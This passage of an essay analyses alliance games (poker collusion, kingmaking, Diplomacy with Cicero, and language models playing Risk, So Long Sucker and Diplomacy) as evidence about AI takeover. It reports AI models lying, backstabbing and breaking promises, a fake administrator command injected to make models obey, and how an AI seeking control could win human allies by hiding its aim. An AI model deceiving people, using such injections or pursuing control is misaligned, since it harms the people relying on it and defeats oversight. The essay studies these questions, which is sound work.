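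In three-player Kuhn poker, each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one card, and there is a single round of betting with one-chip bets. Leduc poker has two rounds, with a shared card revealed between them and raises of two chips in the first and four in the second. The figures below are the colluders' combined winnings in chips per hand. Acting later is usually an advantage, so the result depends on where the opponent sits. The last column averages the results over the opponent's three possible seats. Without collusion, three equally good players who rotated seats would average zero, so a positive average is the amount the colluders gain by colluding.

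| Game | Opponent acts first | Opponent acts second | Opponent acts third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 2 ranks, two raises a round | 0.8359 | 0.9709 | 0.8359 | 0.881 |
| Leduc, 3 ranks, one raise a round | 0.2765 | 0.3450 | 0.2926 | 0.305 |
| Leduc, 4 ranks, one raise a round | 0.1422 | 0.1420 | 0.0850 | 0.123 |
| Kuhn, 12 cards | 0.0664 | 0.0380 | −0.0140 | 0.030 |
| Kuhn, 4 cards | 0.0379 | 0.0265 | −0.0417 | 0.008 |
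| Kuhn, 3 cards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the first row, the average is $(0.8359 + 0.9709 + 0.8359)/3 \approx 0.881$.

All these games start with three chips in the pot. The colluders take 29 percent of that starting pot per hand in the first version of Leduc poker, and 0.25 percent in four-card Kuhn poker. Pluribus's measured edge over five professionals was about 3 percent of the starting pot. The games are too different for a precise comparison, but the results suggest that an alliance can be worth far more or far less than the skill of the best poker program.

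The zero in the last row has a simple explanation. With three cards and three players, every card is in somebody's hand, so whoever holds the top card knows that she will win. Suppose the opponent puts in extra money only when she has it. A third of the time she wins at least the other players' two chips, and otherwise she loses only her own, so she averages at least

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 2 - \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 = 0.$$

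No agreement between the colluders can change this. Adding a fourth card makes the strategy fail, because she then holds the top card only a quarter of the time and could lose a quarter of a chip per hand by playing as cautiously as before. She has to risk money on hands that may not be best, and the colluders can exploit that.

The colluders' gain doesn't follow a simple rule, such as always growing with the complexity of the game. Adding cards to Kuhn poker raises their average, while going from three ranks to four in Leduc poker cuts it by more than half. There is no published figure for the game that Pluribus played. The 2021 method ran past its six-hour limit on a dice game with three four-sided dice, and hold'em is vastly larger. If two of the professionals had shown each other their cards, they would have been better placed than colluders who had only agreed on a plan, but no one has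 calculated by how much.

A game is therefore better evidence about AI and humanity if an alliance is worth about as much in the game as it would be in the world. Someone who cites Leduc poker to argue that AI won't take over needs a reason to think that people allied against an AI would be in a similar position to the colluders in that game, and someone who cites three-card Kuhn poker to argue that it will needs a reason to think that the AI could find an equally safe way to play.

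Colluders can do well with simple plans. In the first version of Leduc poker, with the opponent acting first, colluders who choose at random between two such plans win 0.70 chips out of a possible 0.84, and those who choose among three win 0.80. In each plan, one partner follows a fixed strategy and only the other randomises.

Finding the best plan is much harder than following it. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* that the difficulty depends on how much the team members' information differs. In the worst case, the work for each step of their method grows in proportion to $(b+1)^{k+1}$, where $b$ is the largest number of options at any decision and $k$ measures that difference. With two options per decision, each increase of one in $k$ triples the work. A large group of people who all know different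 things could therefore be a powerful coalition in principle but unable to work out its best plan.

### Kingmaking

Even without a coalition, a player who cannot win, or does not stand to gain, can determine which of the others wins. This is called kingmaking. Players usually complain about it when someone acts out of spite or friendship, but it can also happen among players who make no mistakes.

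Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013), in *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, found a whole family of Nash equilibria in the four-card game. The first player always begins by checking, which means passing without a bet. The second player then decides how often to bluff with his two weakest cards, anywhere from never to a quarter of the time, and adjusts how often he bets with his best card to match. If $\beta$ is the larger of his two bluffing rates, the players' average winnings in chips per hand are

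$$u_1 = -\tfrac{1}{24}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\beta\right), \qquad u_2 = -\tfrac{1}{48}, \qquad u_3 = \tfrac{1}{24}\left(1+\beta\right).$$

Over 1,000 hands in these seats, the second player loses about 21 chips however often he bluffs, as set by $\beta$, but his choice can raise the first player's loss from about 21 chips to about 31. The third player gains the difference, up to 1/96 of a chip per hand. Every $\beta$ in this range gives an equilibrium, so the first player cannot protect herself by playing better.

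These formulas also confirm that the collusion figures are in chips. When $\beta$ is zero, the third player wins 1/24 of a chip, or 0.0417, the same amount that the perfect colluders in the table lose to an opponent in that seat. Colluding against the player who acts last is therefore no better for them than playing separately and never bluffing with the weakest cards.

Earlier writers had constructed a poker situation in which one player could do this. Szafron and his coauthors showed that it also arises in a game not designed for the purpose. The amounts are tiny because the second player makes only changes that cost him nothing. A player willing to lose money could do more, for instance by folding winning hands to a friend.

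Kingmakers can form an alliance by taking turns to favour each other. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2017) analyses a smaller version of the game in which only the last player can open the betting. For some pot sizes, one player can again move profit between the other two without losing anything. Since seats rotate, two players can agree to favour each other whenever they get the chance.

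The player left out of the alliance has only a limited response. In Billingham's example, where the pot starts at five times the bet, she can sometimes call with her second-best card to shift profit from one ally to the other at no cost to herself. This doesn't hurt allies who share all their winnings, because their combined total stays the same. But if each keeps what he wins, she can make the partnership a bad deal for one of them. She also sits in the last seat a third of the time, and can then choose which ally to favour.

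Kingmaking gives a leading player more people to worry about. Those who would gain from stopping the leader are an obvious danger, but so is anyone who has no stake in the outcome and dislikes or fears the leader. A persuasive leader could also recruit these people, since they lose nothing by helping.

### How a stronger player can fight a coalition

The calculations for toy poker assume that the partners have already formed a coalition, that they share all their winnings, and that their opponent cannot interfere with them. Someone who expects AI takeover can reply that real coalitions have to form, share information and stay together, and that a more capable player can try to prevent each of these.

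Forming a coalition is risky for whoever moves first. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) puts language models in an economic game with this risk. Two poorer players start with 40 points each and a richer one with 150. Each poorer player decides separately whether to give up 10 points to try to take points from the richer one. One of them can send the other a message beforehand, but in some versions a communication error keeps it from arriving.

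To see why a lost message could matter, suppose that a lone attempt fails and loses 10 points, while a joint attempt leaves each partner 30 points better off. If a player thinks that the other will join with probability $p$, trying is worthwhile when

$$30p > 10(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The richer player can stop the pair without defeating it, by making each member think the other will probably stay out. Larger coalitions are more fragile if they need every member. Suppose a player with the same payoffs needs five others to join, and each decides independently. The player should try only if each is at least 76 percent likely to join, because the chance that all five join is then at least $0.76^5 \approx 1/4$. A coalition that can succeed without some of its members is much harder to stop this way.

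A coalition that has formed still needs to share information, so its opponent can gain by cutting off communication. In the example with ten doors, jamming the watcher's messages reduces the searchers' chance from certainty to 1 in 10. Also preventing the searchers from agreeing on a door in advance reduces it to 1 in 100. Listening in can work as well as jamming. If the third player in the coin game learns the result of the partners' secret flip in time, she makes the same choice as they do and pays nothing.

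A coalition is hard to hold together when its members can gain by leaving. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) models two academics, strangers to each other, who might agree to review each other's papers favourably. They meet once and cannot observe each other after submitting their reviews. When they write those reviews, each does better by being honest, whatever the other does, so neither can expect a favour. Neither therefore has a reason to reveal which paper is their own or to make the effort of volunteering for the other's. The model predicts that they never start colluding, however large the prize. Collusion between strangers needs something outside the single encounter to punish those who break the deal.

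Repeated dealings can provide that punishment. Go back to dividing 100 dollars by majority vote, and suppose that Ann and Ben split the money evenly in every round. Carl offers Ben the entire 100 this time just to break them up. Let $\delta$ be what a dollar in the next round is worth to Ben today. If Ben accepts, and every pair is equally likely in later rounds, he gets 100 now and averages 33 a round after that. He should stay with Ann if

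$$\frac{50}{1-\delta} \ge 100 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{100}{3}, \quad\text{that is, if } \delta \ge \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

If nobody would ever deal with Ben again after a betrayal, $\delta \ge 1/2$ would be enough. So an alliance can survive even the largest bribe Carl can pay from one round's money, if its members care enough about the future and expect to meet again. A richer outsider could offer more, and an outsider who convinced Ben that the game was about to end would need to offer much less.

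An AI trying to gain lasting control would have trouble bribing human allies with promises of later rewards. Once it had succeeded, nobody could punish it for breaking those promises, so an ally who understood its aim would have little reason to believe them. The AI could get around this by paying in advance, hiding its aim, or recruiting people who wanted it to win anyway.

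## Diplomacy: why winning requires being understood and trusted

Players in Diplomacy form alliances by talking during a war in which each wants the others' land, whereas an alliance in the vote over 100 dollars was only a way to split money. To win at Diplomacy, an AI has to predict what people will do, and people have to be willing to rely on it.

### The rules that make allies necessary

The seven players command Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey on a map of 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. A player who controls 18 centres wins outright. Everyone starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each. Each additional centre supports one more unit. Once players have claimed all the neutral centres, they can grow only by taking centres from each other.

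All units are equally strong, and an even fight ends in a standoff. Suppose a French army in Belgium attacks Holland, where a German army stands. That is one against one, so nobody moves. If an English fleet in the North Sea supports the attack, it is two against one and the German army has to leave. If a second German unit, in Kiel, supports the army in Holland, the sides are even again and France needs one more supporter.

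A support order must name the exact move it supports. The English fleet adds nothing if it supports an attack from Belgium and France attacks from the Ruhr instead. England can also promise its support and then do nothing, or help Germany. France will find out only when everybody reveals their orders.

Outright wins are uncommon among experienced players, who often work together to keep anyone from reaching 18 centres. Tournaments therefore usually stop at a set date and divide the points. The experiments below mostly score player $i$, who holds $C_i$ centres, by

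$$s_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

If the game stops with five players on 12, 10, 6, 4 and 2 centres, they score 48, 33, 12, 5 and 1 percent. An outright winner scores 100 percent. An even share among the seven players is 14.3 percent. These rules reward only conquest, although some variants reward peace.

### Why practice against itself is not enough

Pluribus learned poker by playing against copies of itself. Noam Brown, one of its two creators, later helped try the same approach on Diplomacy. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a program called DORA, which was trained without any human games. It played a version without talk, where players can signal to each other only through their moves.

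The method worked in the two-player version of the game, France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand as often as they liked. It averaged 87 percent of the points, or 78 percent after a correction for luck.

With seven players, self-play has a problem that extra computing power can't solve. Suppose two allies stand north and south of an enemy province. They can take it if one attacks and the other supports, and it doesn't matter which does which. A program trained only with copies of itself may settle on the rule that the northern ally attacks. If people follow the opposite rule, then when the program is in the north, both allies attack and block each other. When it is in the south, both support and nobody attacks. Neither player has made a mistake, because both rules are equilibria.

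Ann, Ben and Carl had the same problem on the clock face, but it doesn't seem to arise in six-player poker. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) suggests that self-play was enough for poker because poker players have few opportunities to cooperate.

DORA's makers tested how well its conventions fitted with those of other programs by placing one copy of a program in games with six copies of another. One of the other programs was SearchBot, which Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2021) had built from human games and a short lookahead search. SearchBot had ranked in the top 2 percent of human players on a popular Diplomacy website. Another program started from human play and improved through self-play, but still drew its candidate moves from human habits.

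| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started program | 2.2% |

The games between the two versions of DORA are the best evidence that conventions matter. The two came from the same training method with different random numbers, so a difference in skill can't explain why each did badly among copies of the other. SearchBot's 1.1 percent is harder to interpret, because DORA may also have been better at tactics.

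*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports how DORA later did against people. In the study, 62 people played 200 games without talking to each other, with one program and six humans in each game. DORA averaged 13 percent over 50 games, with a standard error of 3, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. Its method had beaten top players one on one, but DORA was only a roughly average player in these seven-player games.

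Three experts reviewed some of these games without knowing which program had played. One thought that DORA misjudged what people were likely to do and didn't account for vindictiveness. For example, as Turkey it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. Another saw "a habit of attacking too many people at once", without allowing for how this would turn them against it. Copies of DORA don't hold grudges, so self-play hadn't trained it to anticipate them.

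### Planning that stays close to human play

The same tournament tested a remedy. Two versions of a program called Diplodocus also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for straying from human habits. In simplified form, the program chooses move $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Here $\tau(a)$ is how often people would choose move $a$ in that position, estimated from human games. $Q(a)$ is the average score the move would bring, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the program follows human habits. Suppose people choose one move four times as often as another, but the rarer move would score 10 percentage points more. Setting $\lambda = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the rarer move by $e \approx 2.7$, so the program plays it about 40 percent of the time. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the factor is about 22,000 and the program almost always plays it.

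Diplodocus predicts the other players using a range of values for $\lambda$, because some people follow habit more than others, but it chooses its own moves using a low value. It therefore searches for good moves against opponents who play roughly like people, rather than playing like a person itself.

The two versions averaged 27 and 26 percent over 50 games each, with standard errors of 4 percentage points, and ranked first and third. Their makers caution that these errors are too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. The gap to DORA's 13 percent is much clearer. All three experts picked a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like as an ally, though they disagreed about which version.

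### How Cicero added conversation

Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and their colleagues at Meta presented in 2022, plays the full game with talk. It joins a planner of this kind to a language model that learned from nearly 13 million messages in 40,408 human games. To write to another player, it goes through four steps:

1. It predicts everyone's moves from the board and from its conversations with them.
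2. It picks a move for itself and one for the person it is writing to. The second must be a move that this person might plausibly make, and among such moves Cicero takes the one that helps it most.
3. The language model writes a message that fits these two moves.
4. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give away too much.

Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message. In one test position, Cicero, playing France, had offered England a truce. When England accepted, Cicero predicted an 85 percent chance that the English fleet would withdraw, and pulled back its own. When England refused, it predicted a roughly 90 percent chance of an attack and kept its armies on the coast. When England asked it to abandon two valuable regions as part of the deal, it kept its armies where they were.

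That caution comes from the planner. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, show how easily someone could manipulate a program that only imitated people. The imitation model was 94 percent sure that England would land an army in Norway. Then Russia thanked England for agreeing to land it in Belgium, though England hadn't agreed to this. The model raised the probability of Belgium to 85 percent, because in human games such thanks usually follow a real agreement. Cicero's planner also checks whether a move would benefit the player making it.

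Cicero's messages are mostly honest in that they match its plan at the time it writes them. But it can change that plan before the turn ends, and an ally who relied on the message may then feel betrayed.

### What Cicero's score measured

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score against 82 different people was 25.8 percent, more than double their average of 12.4 percent. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game. Among the 19 who had played at least five, it came second, behind a person who averaged 35 percent over 11 games.

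"More than double" makes the lead sound larger than it was. The scores in each game add up to 100 percent, so a player who averages 25.8 leaves an average of

$$\frac{100 - 25.8}{6} \approx 12.4$$

for each of the other six. Cicero scored 1.8 times an even share. Its games also stopped at the end of 1908, after eight years of play, so it could score well without coming close to 18 centres. The average doesn't show how often it won outright, and a program can be good at collecting a large share without being able to conquer a table that has united against it.

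The short rounds probably also helped Cicero. A person can hold only a few proper conversations in five minutes, whereas Cicero ran a separate process for each of the six other players. Its makers suspect that the time pressure also helped hide its mistakes, and they expect longer negotiations to be harder for it.

### Tactics or persuasion?

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) investigates whether Cicero won through its moves or its words. In the study's 24 games, two to four people played against copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. A copy of Cicero won 20 games. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games on average if all players were equally good. Equally matched players would produce 20 or more Cicero wins only about once in a hundred tries, so Cicero seems to have been stronger than these people.

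To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues had all players enter their planned moves before the talking began. They counted an attempt to persuade as successful if the other player then made a suggested move that had not been part of the plan. People and Cicero made such attempts in about 8 percent of their messages. People succeeded with other people 21.1 percent of the time, while Cicero succeeded with people 10.9 percent of the time. The measure misses some useful talk, such as reassuring a nervous ally who then sticks to the plan. Cicero still won most of the games despite its lower success rate at persuasion.

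Cicero's tactical strength could explain this. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders in a turn, and a computer can compare far more of them in a few minutes than a person can. A player who uses units more effectively can win with average or below-average diplomacy.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which all seven players were copies of Cicero, but only three could send messages. The most useful kind of message brought only 0.2 more centres than random messages, with a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 0.9, while playing France rather than Russia brought 2.8 more. These games are weak evidence about the value of talking to people, because copies of Cicero already plan alike and may have little useful information to exchange.

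Brown and colleagues' own simulations gave a very different result. Against six programs that imitated people, Cicero scored 32 percent when it could send messages and 13.7 percent when it couldn't. Sending about four times as many messages raised its score to 50.4 percent, and turning off the filters that blocked nonsense didn't lower its score. The imitators had learned that friendly players send many messages, so they treated a talkative player as a friend whatever the messages said. Real people would presumably be harder to win over this way.

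The most direct evidence comes from Cicero's games in the league, where Brown and colleagues counted how often one player supported another's move and the other player made that move. This would have happened 2.1 times a game with the orders Cicero had planned before any talk, and it happened 2.6 times with its final orders, compared with 3.5 for the human players. So conversation improved Cicero's cooperation with people, but not to the human level.

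### What changes when people know

Nobody told the people in Cicero's league games that they were playing with an AI, although the website said in general terms that it took part in AI research. Brown and colleagues wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they expected that players who knew an AI was playing would try to identify it and then be biased for or against working with it. They revealed its identity to everyone after the experiment. No message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed, though one player said in a chat after a game that they suspected one of its accounts.

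The researchers had good reason to expect players to be biased against a known AI. In earlier games without communication, several players said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it, but often couldn't. The organisers of the Diplodocus tournament told players that each game included an AI, but kept all the players anonymous. They pointed out that attacking the AI together is a simple way to break the symmetry among seven equal players. At the start of a game, players have little reason to attack one neighbour rather than another, so a known AI gives the other six an obvious target to agree on.

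Wongkamjan and colleagues told people that they would face a computer and asked them to mark their own lies. By the study's counts, people lied in about 5.3 percent of their messages to Cicero (273 of 5,151) and 2.0 percent of their messages to other people (45 of 2,276). The study reports a proportionally wider gap, 3.7 against 0.6 percent, because it divides both counts by the total number of messages people sent.

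People were also more suspicious of Cicero. They took 14.4 percent of its messages for lies, compared with 7.1 percent of those from other people. Yet Cicero seems to have broken commitments less often. The study's automatic detector flagged broken commitments in 0.76 percent of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5 percent of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, so these rates are rough. The results don't show whether people distrusted Cicero because they knew it might be a machine or because of how it wrote.

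Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know that such programs exist. Their evidence is a score, with a maximum of 1, that combines how many of the players' guesses were right with how many of the bots they found. It rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. But about two thirds of a person's opponents were bots, so by the usual formula someone who called every opponent a bot would have scored about 0.8. The rise suggests that players learned something, but the final score alone is weak evidence that they could tell Cicero from a person.

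Cicero's wins against people who knew about it are weak evidence that an AI doesn't need to hide. In most of these games, copies of Cicero held at least four of the seven seats, so the people could not have outnumbered it. Even when four people played, they faced three copies. None of these experiments put one AI, known to everyone, at a table with six people who were free to unite against it. That game would most closely match the situation titotal imagines, in which the world's armies face a single machine.

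### How far present systems meet the condition

To do well with human allies, an AI must be able to predict them, and they must trust it. Current language models have a head start on prediction because they learn people's language and many of their conventions from human text, while DORA had neither. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game, including the talk between players.

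Later training could weaken this advantage. In the Diplodocus study, another program started from human play and then trained through self-play, with no penalty for departing from human moves. It drifted away from them and averaged 15 percent against a mixed group of programs. The two versions of Diplodocus, which used the same network design, averaged 28 and 29 percent. Developers now train language models further by rewarding success at tasks. A model that practises mainly with other AIs could pick up habits that people find hard to read, even though it started from human text.

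There is less evidence about trust. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) still describes the negotiating behaviour of language models and people as potentially "rather different", but bases this on the 2024 study of Cicero. Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and today's models would probably persuade people more often. Better writing may not remove the suspicion people felt towards a player they knew might be a machine. Cicero's league result is therefore stronger evidence for predictions about an AI that can pass as a person than about one that has to win allies openly as an AI.

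## Language models in alliance games, against each other and against people

Cicero needed a planner built for Diplomacy and a language model trained on its players' messages. In many newer experiments, researchers instead give general-purpose language models the rules as text and ask for the next move. This makes it easy to run hundreds of alliance games, but most of them include no people. The few games with people suggest that results among AIs poorly predict how the same models would do against people.

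### One person against three models

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted the board game Risk so that winning would depend less on calculation and more on dealing with the other players. They wanted to avoid a problem that Wongkamjan and colleagues had pointed out in Diplomacy, where a player with good enough tactics can win without being especially persuasive.

Four players share a map of 12 territories. Ten of these make up four regions, one in each corner, and the other two are crossing points. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two regions in opposite corners, and the first to do so wins. There are only two such pairs of regions, so any two players want either the same pair or entirely different regions. Players with different goals can help each other for most of the game if they can identify each other, but each still loses if the other finishes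 first.

Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, a player places new troops, may attack neighbours in fights decided by dice, and may open one private conversation of up to eight messages. Players can break any deal they make. Each turn, a player can also give two troops to rivals. These troops are useless to the giver, so the only downside of giving them away is that a rival gets stronger.

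Forty students and faculty members at the University of California, Berkeley, played 82 games, each against three models from a pool of six. Three models were strong at the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast) and three were weaker. People won 41.5 percent of their games, compared with an even share of 25 percent. O'Neill and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with models in place of the people. Models picked at random from the pool won 22.0 percent, significantly less than people ($p = 0.0057$). Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 percent, which was not significantly different from the people's win rate ($p = 0.86$).

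The estimate that Gemini and people were level is imprecise. If we treat the games as independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from Gemini doing 12 percentage points worse than people to doing 18 points better.

The people's lead over the pool was also fairly modest. O'Neill and colleagues compare players with a formula in which each has a strength $s$, and the chance that player $i$ wins is that player's share of the total strength at the table:

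$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

If a person of strength $s$ faces three opponents of strength 1, a win rate of 41.5 percent means that $s/(s+3) = 0.415$, so $s$ is about 2.1. The person was therefore about twice as likely to win as any one opponent. That makes them near equals, with a far smaller gap than the one between an amateur chess player and Stockfish.

People bargained harder than the models did. They promised troops to a partner an average of 0.06 times per deal and received such promises 0.35 times, or about six for each one they gave. The mixed pool gave 0.38 and received 0.28. Getting more out of allies may not explain why people won, because Gemini gave 0.52 and received 0.27 but won about as often. Either Gemini's promises brought it some other benefit, such as being left alone, or it made up the loss on the board.

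The paper reports that people closed a deal in 73.5 percent of negotiations in one place and 83.5 percent in another, both below the models' 94 percent. The abstract also calls people "significantly less reliable partners" than the models, but people kept 65.4 percent of their agreements and the mixed pool kept 70.2 percent, a gap that could easily be chance ($p = 0.43$). Only Gemini, at 77.7 percent, was significantly more reliable than people. Keeping agreements did not imply honesty in this game, since Gemini also misled its partners more often than the pool did, in 31 percent of negotiations compared with 20 percent.

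### What a player gains from having partners

O'Neill and colleagues tested how much alliances matter by changing one model's behavior and leaving the other three models unchanged. They ran each version from 162 starting positions.

| Change to one player | Win rate | $p$, compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | |
| Cannot negotiate | 12.3% | 0.013 |
| Told to keep to one partner | 16.7% | 0.10 |
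| Told to demand better deals | 30.9% | 0.024 |
| Told to ask for troops | 30.9% | 0.041 |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 |

When one player could not negotiate, its wins fell by almost half, but the other three talked about as much as before. When all four players could negotiate, they held 2,427 conversations. If each player started a quarter of those, the other three started about 1,820. With one player silenced, they held 1,777. They made each other the offers they would have made to the silent player.

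The drop therefore measures the disadvantage of being left out while others make deals, like the third voter when the other two split 100 dollars between them. It doesn't measure the value of talking itself, because if nobody could talk, the four players would still each win a quarter of the games on average. Even when isolated, the silent player won 20 of its 162 games.

The drop from 22.2 to 16.7 percent in the result for a single partner could well be chance. The instruction also made less difference than one might expect, lowering the average number of opponents the model approached per game from 1.51 to 1.20, out of three. The loyal model misled its partners in 7 percent of negotiations, down from 21 percent, and kept more of its agreements, but it won no more often. If the drop is real, a likely reason is that only one player can win, so a permanent ally spends the whole game strengthening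 a player it will have to beat.

When the prompt encouraged deception, the model misled someone in 83 percent of negotiations, up from 21 percent. It still kept 62 percent of its agreements, down from 71 percent, so it mostly did what it had promised while misleading others about why. The deception worked against language models that agree to nearly every deal and don't remember earlier games. The prospect of future rounds kept Ben loyal to Ann when Carl tried to bribe him, but here that prospect ends with the game. Nobody tested the deceptive prompt against people.

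The deception prompt also had no clear advantage over the other two aggressive prompts, with 53 wins against 50 for each of them. All three told the model to push harder for its own victory, and some of the gain may come from that alone. The baseline win rate may also have been slightly low by chance. The players in all four seats came from the same pool, so an unchanged player should win about 25 percent of games unless its seat was worse. Measured from 25 percent, the gains from the prompts are a little smaller and the drop from silence is larger.

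### So Long Sucker

People beat the models by a much larger margin in So Long Sucker, a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Players capture piles of chips, and anyone who runs out of chips needs a gift from another player to stay in. The last player left wins, so every alliance has to end. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026), the web page of a project that put the game online, describes 146 games among four models and then 605 games in which one person faced three models.

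Among the models, Gemini 3 Flash won 70 percent of the longest games, in which each player starts with seven chips. One of its tricks was to offer to look after the other players' chips in an "alliance bank", which it later declared closed. The other three models won 20, 10 and 0 percent of these games. These percentages could come from as few as ten games, so the exact size of the lead means little.

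People then won 535 of their 605 games, or 88.4 percent, and Gemini's win rate fell to 3.7 percent. That drop exaggerates how badly Gemini did, because the three models at the table had only 11.6 percent left to share, or about 3.9 percent each. Gemini was about average among the models, but it had lost its lead over them. Qwen3 32B, which had won none of the long games among AIs, did best against people, with 9.4 percent. The AI-only games therefore did not predict which model would be the most dangerous opponent for a person.

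The project's makers conclude that AI deception works on AIs but not yet on humans. Their data don't really test this, because the alliance bank came up only seven times in 607 games with people, so people had few chances to fall for it. The makers also count 1,245 "gaslighting" phrases in these games, but 1,000 of them are "as promised", which an honest player might also say.

A better explanation is that the models failed to unite. When a model captured a pile, it targeted another model 86 percent of the time. Random targeting would give 67 percent with all four players still in the game, and less once models started dropping out. So the models targeted the person less often than chance would predict, although the person was the player most likely to beat them.

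Models did no better against people when they were copies of each other. Four copies of Gemini playing among themselves took orderly turns and each won about a quarter of the games. But when three copies faced a person, the person won 22 of 25 games, and people won 192 of 207 against three copies of Kimi K2. The makers suggest that mixed teams are harder to beat, but their most striking case, a human win rate of 60 percent, comes from five games. Across all the line-ups they list, people won 86 percent of games against mixed teams and 91 percent against copies.

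This is quite close to the situation in the takeover argument, with the roles reversed. A human player faced three much weaker players who were free to unite, and won nearly nine times in ten. Someone who expects AI takeover can fairly cite this result against the idea that weaker players will automatically gang up on a stronger one. But the weaker players began each game with no memory of the hundreds that people had already won, while people worried about an AI could study its record and warn each other.

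The 88.4 percent figure calls for some caution. The players were volunteers who came across the game online, and the models were mostly small or cheap ones even in early 2026. Only 605 of 6,047 sessions ended in a finished game. The game's makers reply that only 20 of the 2,900 people who played at least one turn and then left had been eliminated. But a player can be losing long before being eliminated, so many of them may still have left because they were losing. Even so, the human win rate would fall to an equal share of 25 percent only if fewer than one in eight of those who left were on course to win. People were almost certainly better than these models, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

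### Diplomacy with nobody human at the table

*Democratizing Diplomacy* covers many models, including some of the largest of mid-2025, but no human players. Each model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better.

Prompts also mattered a great deal. Devstral-Small won three games out of ten as France with ordinary instructions, and nine out of ten when told to attack constantly. Luck would rarely produce so large a difference ($p \approx 0.02$). Experienced human players often unite to stop a leader, but the six opposing copies evidently failed to do so.

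After each round of talks in Diplomacy, the players rated one another from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally). For nearly every model tested, the ratings that France received fell steeply as it gained supply centres. This may look like fear of growing power, but a country in Diplomacy grows mainly by taking its neighbours' land, so the fall may only reflect resentment over lost territory.

Claude Opus 4 was the exception and kept the others' goodwill as it grew. This fits the makers' impressions from Every's *AI Diplomacy* (2025), a streamed contest in which 18 models competed seven at a time, each sending up to five messages before every move. Every ran dozens of games, some 36 hours long, according to its *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?*. The makers wrote on Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* that OpenAI's o3 won by lying and backstabbing, while Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing.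 Because the line-ups varied, these impressions are better treated as anecdotes than as measurements.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* also suggests that good relations can hold a player back, but the scores it reports for o3 and Kimi-K2 are no evidence either way. The score adds up how long a player survived, how many centres it held and a bonus for winning early. Without talk, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points ($p = 0.021$). With talk, its lead was only 0.65 points ($p = 0.79$), perhaps because it was reluctant to attack its friends. Only the first lead is statistically significant, but the difference between the two leads is not. The $p$-values imply standard errors of roughly 1.3 and 2.4 points, so the leads differ by 2.4 points with a standard error of about 2.7.

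Some tactics that work on models in these games would not work on people. In one Diplomacy experiment, a model playing Turkey had a single negotiation phase to win over the other powers, which were all copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, and all regarded Turkey as an enemy. Its most effective tactic was inserting a fake administrator's command that ordered the reader to obey, which succeeded 31 percent of the time. Lying succeeded 11 percent of the time, and appeals to reason, empathy or fairness had little effect. In So Long Sucker, people tried much the same trick on their AI opponents in 12 games and none of the models obeyed, so the trick's success depends on which model it targets.

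The models also broke between 35 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51 percent (Kimi-K2) of their promises in Diplomacy. Some of these may have been blunders, since the count includes failures to act and the game rejected between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders as invalid. *When Agents Lie* (2026) describes experiments in which each model privately writes down what it intends, then makes an announcement, and then acts, so blunders can be distinguished from planned deception. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had privately planned to break more than 90 percent of the announcements they broke.

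### Newer models and the missing game

Results like these go out of date within months. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, in which a small evil team hides among the good players and kills them one by one. Only the evil players know who their teammates are. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, wins about 92 percent of its games against Claude Opus 4.6, a flagship model from that February. The models that people matched in *Cooperate to Compete* date from around the time of Opus 4.6 or earlier, so people may no longer match the best models.

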